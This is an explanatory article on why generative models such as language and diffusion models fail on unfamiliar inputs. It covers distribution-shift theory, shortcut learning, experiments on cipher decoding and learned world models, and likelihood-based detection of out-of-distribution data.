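# Generative Models on Unfamiliar Inputs: Why They Fail and How Adversarial Testing Measures Robustness

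## Training distribution, test distribution and unfamiliar inputs

A generative model is a machine-learning system that produces data, such as text, images or video, resembling its training data. The language models behind chatbots are one example. Statisticians treat the training data as a sample from a probability distribution, which describes how likely each possible input is. An input is in-distribution if it comes from that distribution, and out-of-distribution, or unfamiliar, if it comes from a different one or from a region where training examples were rare or absent. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of a model's training data and the distribution of inputs it receives in use.

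Classical learning theory mostly concerns the case with no shift, where training and test examples come from the same distribution. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, compares this usual assumption to a contract. The assumption often fails in deployment, such as when a medical model is used at another hospital, or when a language model is given questions about new laws or questions phrased in new ways. A model can then fail badly on inputs that look, to a person, much like the ones it handled well. The form of the training objective partly explains this.

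### Training objectives

An autoregressive language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. Any probability distribution over sequences of tokens splits exactly into a product of next-token probabilities:

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Because of this factorisation, the network only has to learn to assign a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. To generate text, the surrounding software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the network again.

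Training adjusts the network's weights (its numerical parameters) to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p(actual next token) over the training text. The loss at a position is 0.69 if the network gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01. The average is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true conditional frequencies in the training distribution. Because the loss is an average, a type of context that accounts for one position in a million contributes about a millionth of the total, so training does little to correct the predictions there, and it does nothing directly to correct predictions in contexts that never occur. The network's outputs in such contexts are a by-product of what it learned from others. Developers usually then train the model on instructions, human preferences and problems with checkable answers, and each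 of these stages also optimises an average over its own collection of prompts.

Many image and video generators are diffusion models. During training, a network receives a real image with a random amount of noise added to its pixels, together with the noise level and usually a caption. The network learns to predict the noise, and the loss is the mean squared error. To make a new image, the software starts from pure noise, then repeatedly uses the network to estimate the noise and removes part of it until a clean image remains. Up to a rescaling, the predicted noise is an estimate of the score, the gradient of the log probability density, which points in the direction where a noisy image becomes more probable fastest. A video model does the same with a block of frames. The loss is an average over the training data, so the estimate is best constrained near the kinds of images that were common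 in that data.

### Average error and worst error

Let f be the model, x an input, y a correct output and ℓ(f(x), y) the loss on that input, in the simplest case 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. P is the training distribution, Q is any other distribution, and S is a set of inputs that a tester allows. Evaluations of a model estimate one of these quantities:

| Quantity | Definition | Kind of test |
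|---|---|---|
| R(P) | average of ℓ(f(x), y) over examples from P | ordinary test on held-back data |
| R(Q) | average of ℓ(f(x), y) over examples from Q | shift test |
| W(S) | largest ℓ(f(x), y) for any x in S | adversarial test |

If every input that Q can produce lies in S, then R(Q) cannot exceed W(S). A proven upper bound on W(S) would therefore cover every shift inside S, which makes it the most valuable of the quantities and the hardest to obtain. Testers search for bad inputs, which gives only a lower bound. A failure shows that W(S) is at least as high as the error on that input, but S may still contain failures when a search finds none.

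The choice of S matters as much as the search. Zhao discusses a related quantity, the worst average error over a set of environments such as hospitals, time periods or groups of users. Zhao notes that if the set is too wide, no model can keep this error low, because the set will include environments where the correct answers are arbitrary. A set that is too narrow can leave out the shift that matters in practice.

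R(P) and R(Q) can differ widely for the same model. Suppose a model is wrong on every input in some region A and has 99% accuracy everywhere outside it. If A holds 0.1% of the probability under P, errors in A lower average accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, and the model scores 98.9% on the ordinary test. If 30% of the inputs from a group of users fall in A, those errors lower accuracy by up to 30 points, and the model scores 69.3% in use.

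The ordinary test is unlikely to reveal the problem, because a set of 1,000 questions drawn from P contains one from A on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. A tester who knew the new proportions could reweight the old results, multiplying each answer by the ratio of its type's frequency under Q to its frequency under P. But each question from A would then have a weight of 300, so a single one would contribute 30% of the estimate. In practice the tester has to collect more examples from A.

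### Types of shift

The joint distribution of inputs and correct outputs is the product of P(x), the frequency of each input, and P(y | x), the relation between an input and its correct output. Covariate shift changes only P(x). For instance, a model trained mostly on edited prose may receive questions in dialect, but the correct answers to those questions stay the same. Concept shift changes P(y | x). After a tax reform, the question "what is the current rate of sales tax?" can have the same wording but a new correct answer. A model that had learned the old distribution perfectly would get it wrong, and more data from before the reform would not help. Label shift changes the frequency of each correct output, while the distribution of inputs for a given output stays the same.

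These names involve assumptions that are easy to forget. In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (2023), Breitholtz and Johansson point out that nobody can verify covariate shift statistically. In the setting they study, the tester has inputs from the new domain but no correct answers for them, and so must rely on judgement to decide whether the relation between inputs and answers has stayed the same.

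Covariate shift covers two situations, one much harder than the other. In the example above, region A was rare under P but present, so the training data held some information about it. The harder situation is when Q produces inputs outside the support of P, which is roughly the set of inputs that P can produce. Zhao gives a short proof that no method relying on the training data alone can guarantee low error in this case. The proof uses two worlds that agree on every input P can produce but have opposite correct answers on the rest. Their training data are identical, so the learner ends up with the same model in both, and that model must be wrong on the disputed inputs in at least one of them.

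This result means that any claim that a model is reliable on inputs outside the support depends on an assumption about what stays constant. Models often do well on such inputs even without a guarantee, because the real world is more regular than the pair of worlds in the proof and because a network's architecture and training favour some extrapolations over others.

### The Ben-David bound

The best-known attempt to limit R(Q) in terms of R(P) comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Their theorem covers binary classification, where a model sorts inputs into two classes. Leaving aside a term for sampling error, it reads:

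R(Q) ≤ R(P) + D + λ

D is the divergence between the two distributions. Any two classifiers in the class under study disagree at some rate under P and some rate under Q, and D is the largest difference between these two rates across all pairs. (The original paper writes D as half of a quantity whose definition includes a factor of two.) The last term, λ, is the best joint error, the smallest sum of errors on P and Q that any one classifier in the class achieves.

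The proof uses triangle inequalities to compare the trained model with that best joint classifier, h\*. The trained model's error on Q is at most the error of h\* on Q plus the rate at which the two disagree on Q. By the definition of the divergence D, their disagreement on Q is at most their disagreement on P plus D. Their disagreement on P is at most the sum of their errors on P. The trained model's error on Q is therefore at most its error on P plus D plus λ, where λ is the sum of the errors of h\* on P and Q.

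A model can do badly on the test distribution Q because it never learned the training distribution P well, because inputs from the two distributions differ in ways its class of classifiers can detect, or because no single classifier works well on both. In the last case, making the two sets of inputs look alike to the model does not help.

The bound is a weak guarantee. Estimating λ requires correct answers from Q, and Ben-David and colleagues concede that anyone with enough of them would hardly need to adapt a model from elsewhere. D also depends on the worst pair of classifiers, although the user cares about one particular model. The survey *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) attributes the looseness of the bound to taking the worst case over both classifiers. This looseness showed up when Ben-David and colleagues tested the theory on Amazon product reviews, using simple linear classifiers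 that labelled each review positive or negative. For models trained on reviews of books or DVDs and applied to reviews of clothing, the estimated distance alone was well above ½, the error rate of a coin toss. The theory did rank the source domains correctly, with more distant ones giving higher error.

The problem is worse for neural networks, which can represent so many functions that finding the worst pair is infeasible. An approximate search would understate D and so invalidate the guarantee. Breitholtz and Johansson therefore set this bound aside and computed four more tractable ones for image classifiers, on one task with digits and another with X-rays, under conditions chosen to be favourable. In their basic form, all four bounds on the error rate were above 1, so they guaranteed nothing, since an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Some became tight once the researchers used part of the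 training data to set the starting point of the analysis. This is progress for small classifiers with a known training set, but it is still some way from a guarantee for a model that writes free text.

### What counts as unfamiliar to a model trained on the web

Everything so far assumes that P is known, but for the large models in current use it mostly is not. In *OODBench*, a benchmark for models that answer questions about images, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) observe that most leading models of this type are closed or release only their weights, so outsiders cannot check a test item against the training data. They also consider the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar ill-defined for such models, which work with an open-ended vocabulary instead of a fixed list of categories.

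There is also no single training distribution P, because models are trained in stages on different data. In *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose defining unfamiliarity separately for each stage. A coding request in an odd format may be ordinary relative to the pretraining text but unfamiliar relative to the later instruction data. If the model then fails, it has failed to follow an instruction, and teaching it more about code would not fix the problem.

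Whether an input is unfamiliar depends on whether the training data contained inputs of the same kind, and therefore on what one counts as a kind. Checking whether the exact input is new does not help, because a great many everyday prompts have never occurred before. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens.

OpenAI's CLIP model matches images with captions. It does not generate anything, but the measurement problem is the same. It did remarkably well on sketches and paintings of objects, which researchers had long used as unfamiliar tests for models trained on photographs. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested whether CLIP did well because it had trained on similar images, by removing the images most similar to the test images from the training set. Performance hardly fell, which looked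 like evidence of genuine generalisation.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, then looked for all images in the test style instead of only near copies. At least 7.9% of about 200 million web images, or some 16 million, were sketches, paintings and similar renditions, as were at least 6.4% of the images in the earlier study's pruned set. They trained one CLIP model on 57 million natural images with the renditions filtered out, and another on a random sample of the same size. On cleaned tests made up of renditions, the first model scored 17.8% and the second 39.6%. The first was slightly ahead on natural images, at 39.7% against 37.0%, so the filtering had not made the model worse overall. A good part of the apparent robustness to an unfamiliar style came from training on images in that style.

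*Contextures* (2025), a theoretical work on how models learn representations, argues that pretraining sets are so large that a test sample is very unlikely to be wholly absent from them. It therefore considers it enough to study subpopulation shift, where the same groups of inputs occur in new proportions. The CLIP results fit this view rather well for styles and topics. The view is less convincing for facts that postdate the training data. Wang and colleagues say that no adjustment of the model can cover such facts unless someone supplies the missing information.

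Nobody can settle the matter in general, so researchers use working definitions. The cleanest approach is to control the training data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a small language model trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of stories written by GPT-4 and presumably free of spelling mistakes. The researchers then inserted typos into a chosen share of the words, which set the size of the shift. Because the model processed text one character at a time, the typos could not change how the text was split into tokens. This approach limits the size of the model, and what holds for a small model may not hold for a large one.

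A second approach is to hold out combinations of object class and style. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports on models trained without any images in one style, or without certain classes of object in that style. Unfamiliarity was a matter of degree. When sketches were held out, clip art and paintings in the training data helped a good deal, while infographics and quick doodles helped little or did slight harm.

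Researchers also test models on longer inputs than those in training, for example by training a model on sums of up to five digits and testing it on sums of ten. Other tests use newly invented rules, such as those of an unpublished puzzle, or ask only about material that appeared after the training data were collected. These last two methods appeal to researchers largely because they can be applied to closed models. Neither guarantees that the test is unfamiliar to the model. A new puzzle may be an old one in a different form, an exam question written last week may closely resemble many earlier ones, and any published test can end up in the next model's training data.

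Lin and colleagues use image-text models to find objects that are only weakly associated with their labels, either because the object is marginal to the scene or because it appears in an unusual form. People then check the selection. This produces about 40,000 yes-or-no questions without requiring access to the training data of the models under test. The method is partly circular, since it selects items partly because some models handle them poorly and then finds that others do too. Lin and colleagues partly address this by comparing their items with the training sets of open models, and they find negligible overlap in meaning.

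## Shortcuts and training frequency

Zhao's pair of worlds showed that the same training data can be compatible with opposite answers on inputs outside the support. Similarly, many different functions fit a training set about equally well, and the loss does not indicate which of them behaves well elsewhere. The function that training produces depends on the architecture, the optimiser, the random starting weights and how often each kind of example occurred.

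### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with about the same error on held-back data from the training distribution. Its simplest example is an epidemic model with two parameters, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D a person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference. Setting β = 0.5 and D = 5 gives a rate of 0.3 per day, as does setting β = 0.35 and D = 20, so both pairs fit the early counts equally well. However, the first pair predicts a peak with about 23% of the population infected at once, and the second a peak of about 58%. In the paper's simulations, the initial guess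 for D determined which pair the fitting procedure returned, and some of the predicted peaks were orders of magnitude apart.

The same thing happens in neural networks with millions of parameters. The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. In a similar experiment, the researchers trained copies of BERT, an early language model, to rate how similar two sentences are. All the copies agreed well with human ratings (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90), but they differed in how strongly they linked professions with gender. The correlation between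 a copy's associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

All 50 copies of the image classifier did worse, by 56 points on average, and the spread between them was small by comparison. Changing the seed explores only a few of the functions that fit the data, as D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment therefore shows that choices with no effect on the ordinary test can matter a good deal elsewhere, but not that chance causes most of the failure. Much of the failure probably comes from tendencies that all the copies share.

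### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were smaller and always at the top left or bottom right. A person would sort the pictures by shape, but sorting by position or by the number of white pixels would also work on the training data and on any test set from the same distribution. The network had learned to sort by position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers placed the shapes at random.

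The network in this example was fully connected, so every pixel had its own weights. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position and could not have taken this shortcut, so the preference for one rule over another came from the architecture. The sum of such preferences is called a model's inductive bias. Geirhos and colleagues also point to the loss. Once a network has found one simple feature that predicts the answer with confidence, cross-entropy is already low, and learning other features would reduce it only slightly.

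Real datasets contain many such features. Classifiers trained on photographs of cows in pastures failed to recognise a cow on a beach. Another model detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, in part from a metal token on the scans, and combined this with the hospital's rate of pneumonia. Both models could still generalise to some new images. The pneumonia model, for example, would presumably have done well on new scans from the same hospitals.

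More training runs would not necessarily fix these failures. In the star and moon example, the rule based on shape is as accurate as the shortcut, so a run with a different seed or architecture might find it. D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with cases where the shortcut carries extra information. In one such case, dermatologists had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they judged cancerous, and a classifier trained on the photographs learned to rely on the ink. The marks reflected knowledge that was not otherwise in the image, so the most accurate model on that data had to use them. Only different data, or an assumption from outside the data, can correct this reliance.

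### Equal loss and different continuations

These examples are classifiers, but the argument also applies to models that generate text. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aabb. The first rule of these strings is that the numbers of a's and b's match, and the second is that no a follows a b. A prompt such as abaa breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in the training distribution. A model can still follow the first rule when it continues the prompt, for instance by adding bb.

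A string that never occurs in the training data, such as abaa, adds nothing to the average loss, however the model continues it. Two models can therefore reach the lowest possible loss and still make completely different predictions about what follows abaa, even with unlimited training data.

To show this, the researchers trained one group of models normally and two others with extra examples, which taught one group to break the first rule on such prompts and the other to keep it. All three groups had a loss of about 0.02 on held-back strings. The normally trained models kept the rule on 43.7% of the impossible prompts, those trained to break it on 0%, and those trained to keep it on 83%. Developers would not normally train a model to break a rule, so the 0% proves only that such a model exists and that the loss would not reveal it. The 43.7% is in some ways more interesting, because nothing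 in the loss rewarded keeping the rule on these prompts. Reizinger and colleagues attribute it to inductive bias. The normally trained models' rate also varied from 34% to 63% across 20 random seeds, much as D'Amour and colleagues would have predicted.

Few prompts to a real language model are impossible under the training distribution, but many are extremely rare. Reizinger and colleagues prove a version of their result for rare prompts. For an idealised training distribution, they construct a model whose predictions are, on average, arbitrarily close to the true probabilities, but which fails to learn a task from examples in its prompt. The construction works because long prompts of this form are so improbable that errors on them barely change the average.

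### Frequent tasks and likely answers

If errors on rare text add little to the training loss, models should be worse at rare tasks than at common ones of equal difficulty. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using shift ciphers among other tasks. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. The decoding procedure is the same for all 25 shifts, but some shifts are much more common online than others. People use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle answers, and shifts of 1 and 3 often appear in explanations of ciphers.

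The researchers used every shift to encode 100 sentences from a news site. Each prompt named the shift and included a worked example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences correctly for a shift of 1, 76% for a shift of 3 and about half for a shift of 13. For every other shift it decoded less than 3%, including 2% for a shift of 2. Difficulty cannot explain this pattern, because a shift of 2 lies between two that the model handled well. Frequency does not explain all of it either, since 13 was by far the most common shift in the web text that McCoy and colleagues examined, but GPT-4's accuracy on it was only the third highest.

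GPT-4 sorted words into alphabetical order with 80% accuracy but into reverse alphabetical order with only 32%. References to alphabetical order are about 150 times as common in web text as references to reverse alphabetical order. For numbers, ascending and descending order are about equally common, and GPT-4's accuracy was 82% for ascending and 80% for descending, so reversing an order was evidently not hard in itself.

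The probability of the answer mattered too. When the hidden message was an ordinary sentence, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages with a shift of 13. When it was a scrambled string of words, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?", the figure was 13%. Many errors replaced an unlikely word with a likelier one of similar spelling, so that a bridge "of their owl" became a bridge "of their own". McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

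P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output)

The first factor measures how well a candidate answer matches the coded message, and the second measures how likely the answer is as a piece of text. In a cipher only one answer matches, so the second factor should make no difference. But a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly gives several candidates some chance of matching, and it tends to choose the most likely text among them. The researchers do not assume that the network carries out this calculation explicitly. They claim only that rare ciphers are harder for language models to decode, not that decoding them is impossible. Most of the tests used prompts that requested only an answer, without intermediate working.

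Writing out the steps helped but did not remove the effect. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024), GPT-4 was made to decode single words one letter at a time. Its accuracy rose from zero on most shifts to an average of 32% across all of them. It was nearly perfect on an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters, so it could do the arithmetic. Three factors affected its accuracy with letters. Accuracy fell as the number of steps through the alphabet grew, which suggests that GPT-4 was following a real but unreliable procedure. Accuracy rose sharply at a shift of 13, which is the most common shift even though it needs the most steps. Accuracy also ranged from 26% to 70% depending on how probable the decoded word was.

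*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to o1-preview, an early reasoning model that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length before answering. The model's accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. The gap between common and rare tasks had mostly closed, but it reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by having the model sort words that all began with the letter i. Even where accuracy was equal, the model sometimes used far more tokens for the rare version. For example, it formed acronyms almost perfectly from both first and second letters, but used many more tokens for the second letters.

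All these figures describe models from 2023 and 2024 and don't show what current systems can decode. Many systems can now write and run a short program, a remedy that McCoy and colleagues suggested in the follow-up, and a program handles a shift of 12 exactly as it does a shift of 13. The work's lasting contribution is the prediction that any errors a model makes will be more common where the task or the answer is rare. Other researchers have pursued this prediction with altered maths problems.

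### The taxi routes and the orbits

A model can also score highly on next-token prediction despite errors in what it has learned about the domain as a whole. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a simplified form of Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a model that gives each column a probability of one in seven, whatever the position, makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

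The researchers then trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a series of turns such as "north" or "south-east". The models' next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time, and they often found the shortest route. But when the researchers reconstructed a map from the models' routes, it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Two routes to the same intersection should also have led a model to accept the same continuations, but often did not. When the researchers forced detours on the models, navigation broke down.

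A follow-up by Vafa and co-workers, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), applied the idea to physics. A transformer trained on 10 million sequences of planetary positions predicted new orbits accurately. The researchers then fine-tuned it on related tasks and found that its extrapolations tended not to rely on the quantities that determine motion in Newton's theory. When they trained it to predict the force on a planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravitation. The model could predict positions without Newton's law because a planet's orbit is close to an ellipse, so its next position can be found by continuing the curve. A loss based on positions would not favour Newton's law over that method.

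Both studies infer what a model has learned from its outputs, and this inference is open to challenge. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activations of the taxi model trained on random routes and found a largely faithful map. For 99.6% of intersections, the activations indicated with at least 90% accuracy whether the taxi was there. When the researchers changed the encoded position to an intersection next to the destination, the model's next turn would reach the destination from there in at least one trial for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. This is evidence that the model uses the map to choose its turns. The evidence for the streets between intersections was somewhat weaker. When they activated one intersection and supplied a turn, the correct next intersection responded most strongly for 77% of streets.

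Beckmann and colleagues trace the illegal turns to the model losing track of the taxi's current intersection. The network represents each intersection as a direction in its activation space, and with over 4,500 intersections in 1,600 dimensions, the directions overlap. Normally the signal for the current intersection is strong enough to dominate. When it weakens, the signal for another intersection can become stronger, and the model makes a turn that would be legal there. The correct signal was weakest when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its goal. Such states made up 0.1% of states in training-like routes but 5.4% in the test used to reconstruct the map. Detours also produced such states by repeatedly pushing the taxi away from its destination, and the model made an illegal turn on 25.6% of rides with detours. When the researchers removed the interference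 from other intersections, the probability of an illegal turn fell by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure.

This weakens the claim that the model never learned the street map. The same objection may apply to the orbits, since a model could represent the Newtonian quantities and still not use them for a new task. But the practical finding about detours still holds, and the new explanation ties it more closely to training frequency, because the model made errors mainly in states that had almost never appeared in training.

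### Classifiers that model the whole input

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that shortcuts are partly caused by discriminative training, in which a model learns only the probability of a label given an input, p(y | x). Such a model can rely on any feature that separates the labels. A generative classifier instead learns p(x | y), the probability of the entire input given each label, and uses Bayes' rule to choose the label. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built such classifiers from diffusion models for images and an autoregressive model for text. To classify an image, they added noise to it, had the network predict that noise once for each possible label, and picked the label with the smallest error.

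They tested this method on five standard benchmarks against four discriminative methods, three of which were designed to counter shortcuts. The shifted test used either data from a new source or the subgroup on which a model did worst, such as blond men in a dataset where nearly all blond people are women. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of this method and of the best discriminative method in each case.

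| Benchmark | Task | Shifted test, discriminative | Shifted test, generative | Ordinary test, discriminative | Ordinary test, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | land bird or water bird | 32.9 | 79.4 | 90.8 | 96.8 |
| CelebA | blond hair or not | 68.9 | 69.4 | 94.1 | 91.2 |
| Camelyon | tumour in tissue samples | 78.3 | 90.8 | 95.2 | 98.3 |
| FMoW | land use in satellite images | 31.8 | 35.8 | 52.1 | 62.8 |
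| CivilComments | toxic online comments | 58.1 | 61.4 | 90.6 | 79.8 |

The generative classifiers did best on all five shifted tests, though on CelebA the margin was negligible and on CivilComments it came with a large loss of ordinary accuracy. Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to the training signal. Once a discriminative model has learned to associate women with blond hair, it classifies most examples confidently. Its loss on them is then close to zero, and so is the gradient that would train it to use the hair itself. A generative model has to account for every part of the image, so its loss stays high if it captures only the shortcut. Consistent with this explanation, the gradient on typical examples in the text benchmark quickly vanished for the discriminative model but not for the generative one.

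The advantage of generative methods over discriminative ones depends on the data. In a simplified problem with one reliable feature and one shortcut, a generative method gave the shortcut almost no weight after as few as 16 training examples, while a discriminative method kept using the shortcut until it had seen thousands. When the reliable feature was made much noisier, the discriminative method did better on both ordinary and shifted tests.

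Chatbots may still rely on shortcuts even though they are generative models, because a language model that answers a question predicts the answer given the question, which is the discriminative direction. Li and colleagues found that training such a classifier to model the text as well did not help. Accuracy on the worst group was 35.7% without this extra training and 35.4% with it, against 61.4% for the generative classifier with the same architecture and size. The generative classifier's advantage came from scoring the whole input under each possible answer. People do not normally use language models this way, and Li and colleagues think it takes too much computation to be practical with diffusion models.

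### Generalisation resistance

Later training can also improve a model on the training tasks without improving it elsewhere. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*, a 2026 conference paper, treats a language model as a mixture of policies, or ways of responding, each tied to certain cues in the input. Further training may then change which policy the model expresses in response to those cues without changing the policies themselves. The researchers first built such a mixture with supervised training, then applied reinforcement learning, which favoured whichever policies earned the most reward on the training inputs. In one experiment, two sets of prompts differed only in a formatting tag. Reinforcement learning on either set drove performance on the other to zero. The researchers built this mixture on purpose and say it may not closely resemble failures that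 arise naturally, so the experiment shows that the mechanism is possible but not how common it is.

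## Probability estimates on unfamiliar inputs

Errors on rare inputs would do less harm if software could detect those inputs and withhold an answer. A generative model seems well suited to detecting them because it learns a probability distribution over inputs and should assign a low probability to an input unlike its training data. Researchers had suggested using density estimates this way by 1994, but the method failed in an unexpected way when image models became good enough to try it on photographs.

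### The likelihood paradox

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Glow is a normalising flow, a network that transforms an image x into a vector z of the same length through a series of reversible steps. The density of an image, which researchers in this field call its likelihood, then follows exactly:

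log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂z/∂x|

The first term is the log density of z under a simple distribution, usually a normal one. The second term measures how much the network stretches the space around x.

The researchers then computed the likelihood of images from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs not used in training. They reported bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. Held-back CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 and house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the densities differ by a factor of about 2³³⁰⁰. A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing also gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing. Two other kinds of generative model showed the same effect, and averaging five copies of Glow did not help. Yet the models trained on CIFAR-10 never generated anything resembling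 a house number. A model trained on house numbers did not show the effect, and gave CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood than house numbers.

These models have largely fallen out of use, but later work shows the same effect in diffusion models. Nalisnick and colleagues offered a partial explanation. House-number images have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them. If the log density curves downwards from a peak, data that cluster more tightly around the peak will have a higher average log density. Their calculation is approximate and covers a simplified Glow in which the stretching term is constant. It predicted that fading images towards mid-grey would raise their likelihood, and this happened for both collections.

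### Typical sets

A normal distribution in many dimensions shows how a region can have a high density and still produce no samples. Let x consist of d independent numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Its log density is

log p(x) = −½‖x‖² − (d/2) log 2π

where ‖x‖ is the distance from the centre, so the density is highest at the centre. But ‖x‖² is a sum of d terms, each with mean 1 and variance 2. The sum has mean d and standard deviation √(2d), which puts the distance itself close to √d, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. For d = 3,072, nearly all samples lie between 53 and 58 units from the centre. The density at the centre is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times the density out there, but the volume near the centre is so small that a sample practically never lands in it. The probability of landing in a thin shell of radius r is proportional to r^(d−1) · e^(−r²/2), which is greatest at r =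 √(d−1).

The typical set of a distribution consists of the inputs whose −log p(x) lies within a tolerance ε of its average value, the entropy H:

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

For the normal distribution above, −log p(x) − H equals ½(‖x‖² − d), so the typical set is a shell with radius near √d. With a suitable ε, it contains almost all the probability but leaves out the point of highest density.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed that image models behave similarly, and that a likelihood far above average should therefore be as suspicious as one far below. Their test averages −log p(x) over a batch of inputs and compares the result with the average over the training data. It flags the batch if the difference exceeds a threshold set using held-out familiar images. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10,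 the test flagged 42% of two-image batches of house numbers and all ten-image batches, and raised false alarms on about 1% of familiar batches.

However, a user rarely has a batch known to come from a single source, and the test fails when the average likelihoods match. When Glow was trained on celebrity faces, its likelihoods for faces and CIFAR-10 images had nearly identical distributions, so no threshold on likelihood alone could have separated the two sets of images.

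Researchers also dispute the explanation. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) reports that a more general version of the test worked well, and concludes that the earlier failures are not clear evidence of badly fitted models. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) summarises the opposing view that unfamiliar images lie outside the support of the training distribution, so their high density must be an estimation error. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) still lists both positions. Typicality explains why a model can give house numbers a high density and never generate them, but not why the density is high in the first place.

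### Image complexity and the biases of flows

One answer is that house numbers are simple images. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) measured an image's complexity by its file size after lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood across a dozen datasets was stronger than −0.9. The study also averaged images of pure noise over larger and larger blocks of pixels. The likelihood rose steadily as the images became coarser, although they never depicted anything.

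Serrà and colleagues therefore subtracted the compressed length L(x), also in bits per dimension:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

A general-purpose compressor amounts to a model of all images, so the score measures how much worse the specialised model does than a general one. The evaluation used AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input receives a more suspicious score than a random familiar one, where 0.5 is chance. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC on house numbers rose from 0.083 to 0.950. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those in CIFAR-10, it rose only from 0.582 to 0.736.

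Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, made a similar correction with a second generative model, trained on the same data with some of the values randomly replaced. The replacement destroys objects but keeps much of the background, so the difference between the two log-likelihoods mostly reflects the objects. The correction raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.095 to 0.931. They also trained a model on DNA from known bacteria and tested it on classes of bacteria discovered later. The likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, and the correction improved the AUROC only from 0.626 to 0.755.

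Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked for the cause inside the network. Each layer of the flows they studied uses one part of the image to predict the rest, and accurate predictions raise the likelihood. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so a layer trained on clothing can predict parts of a handwritten digit almost as well. When the researchers narrowed the network inside each layer so that it could no longer copy such local detail, a flow trained on clothing gave digits a lower likelihood than clothing. The same change reduced the problem for faces and house numbers but did not remove it.

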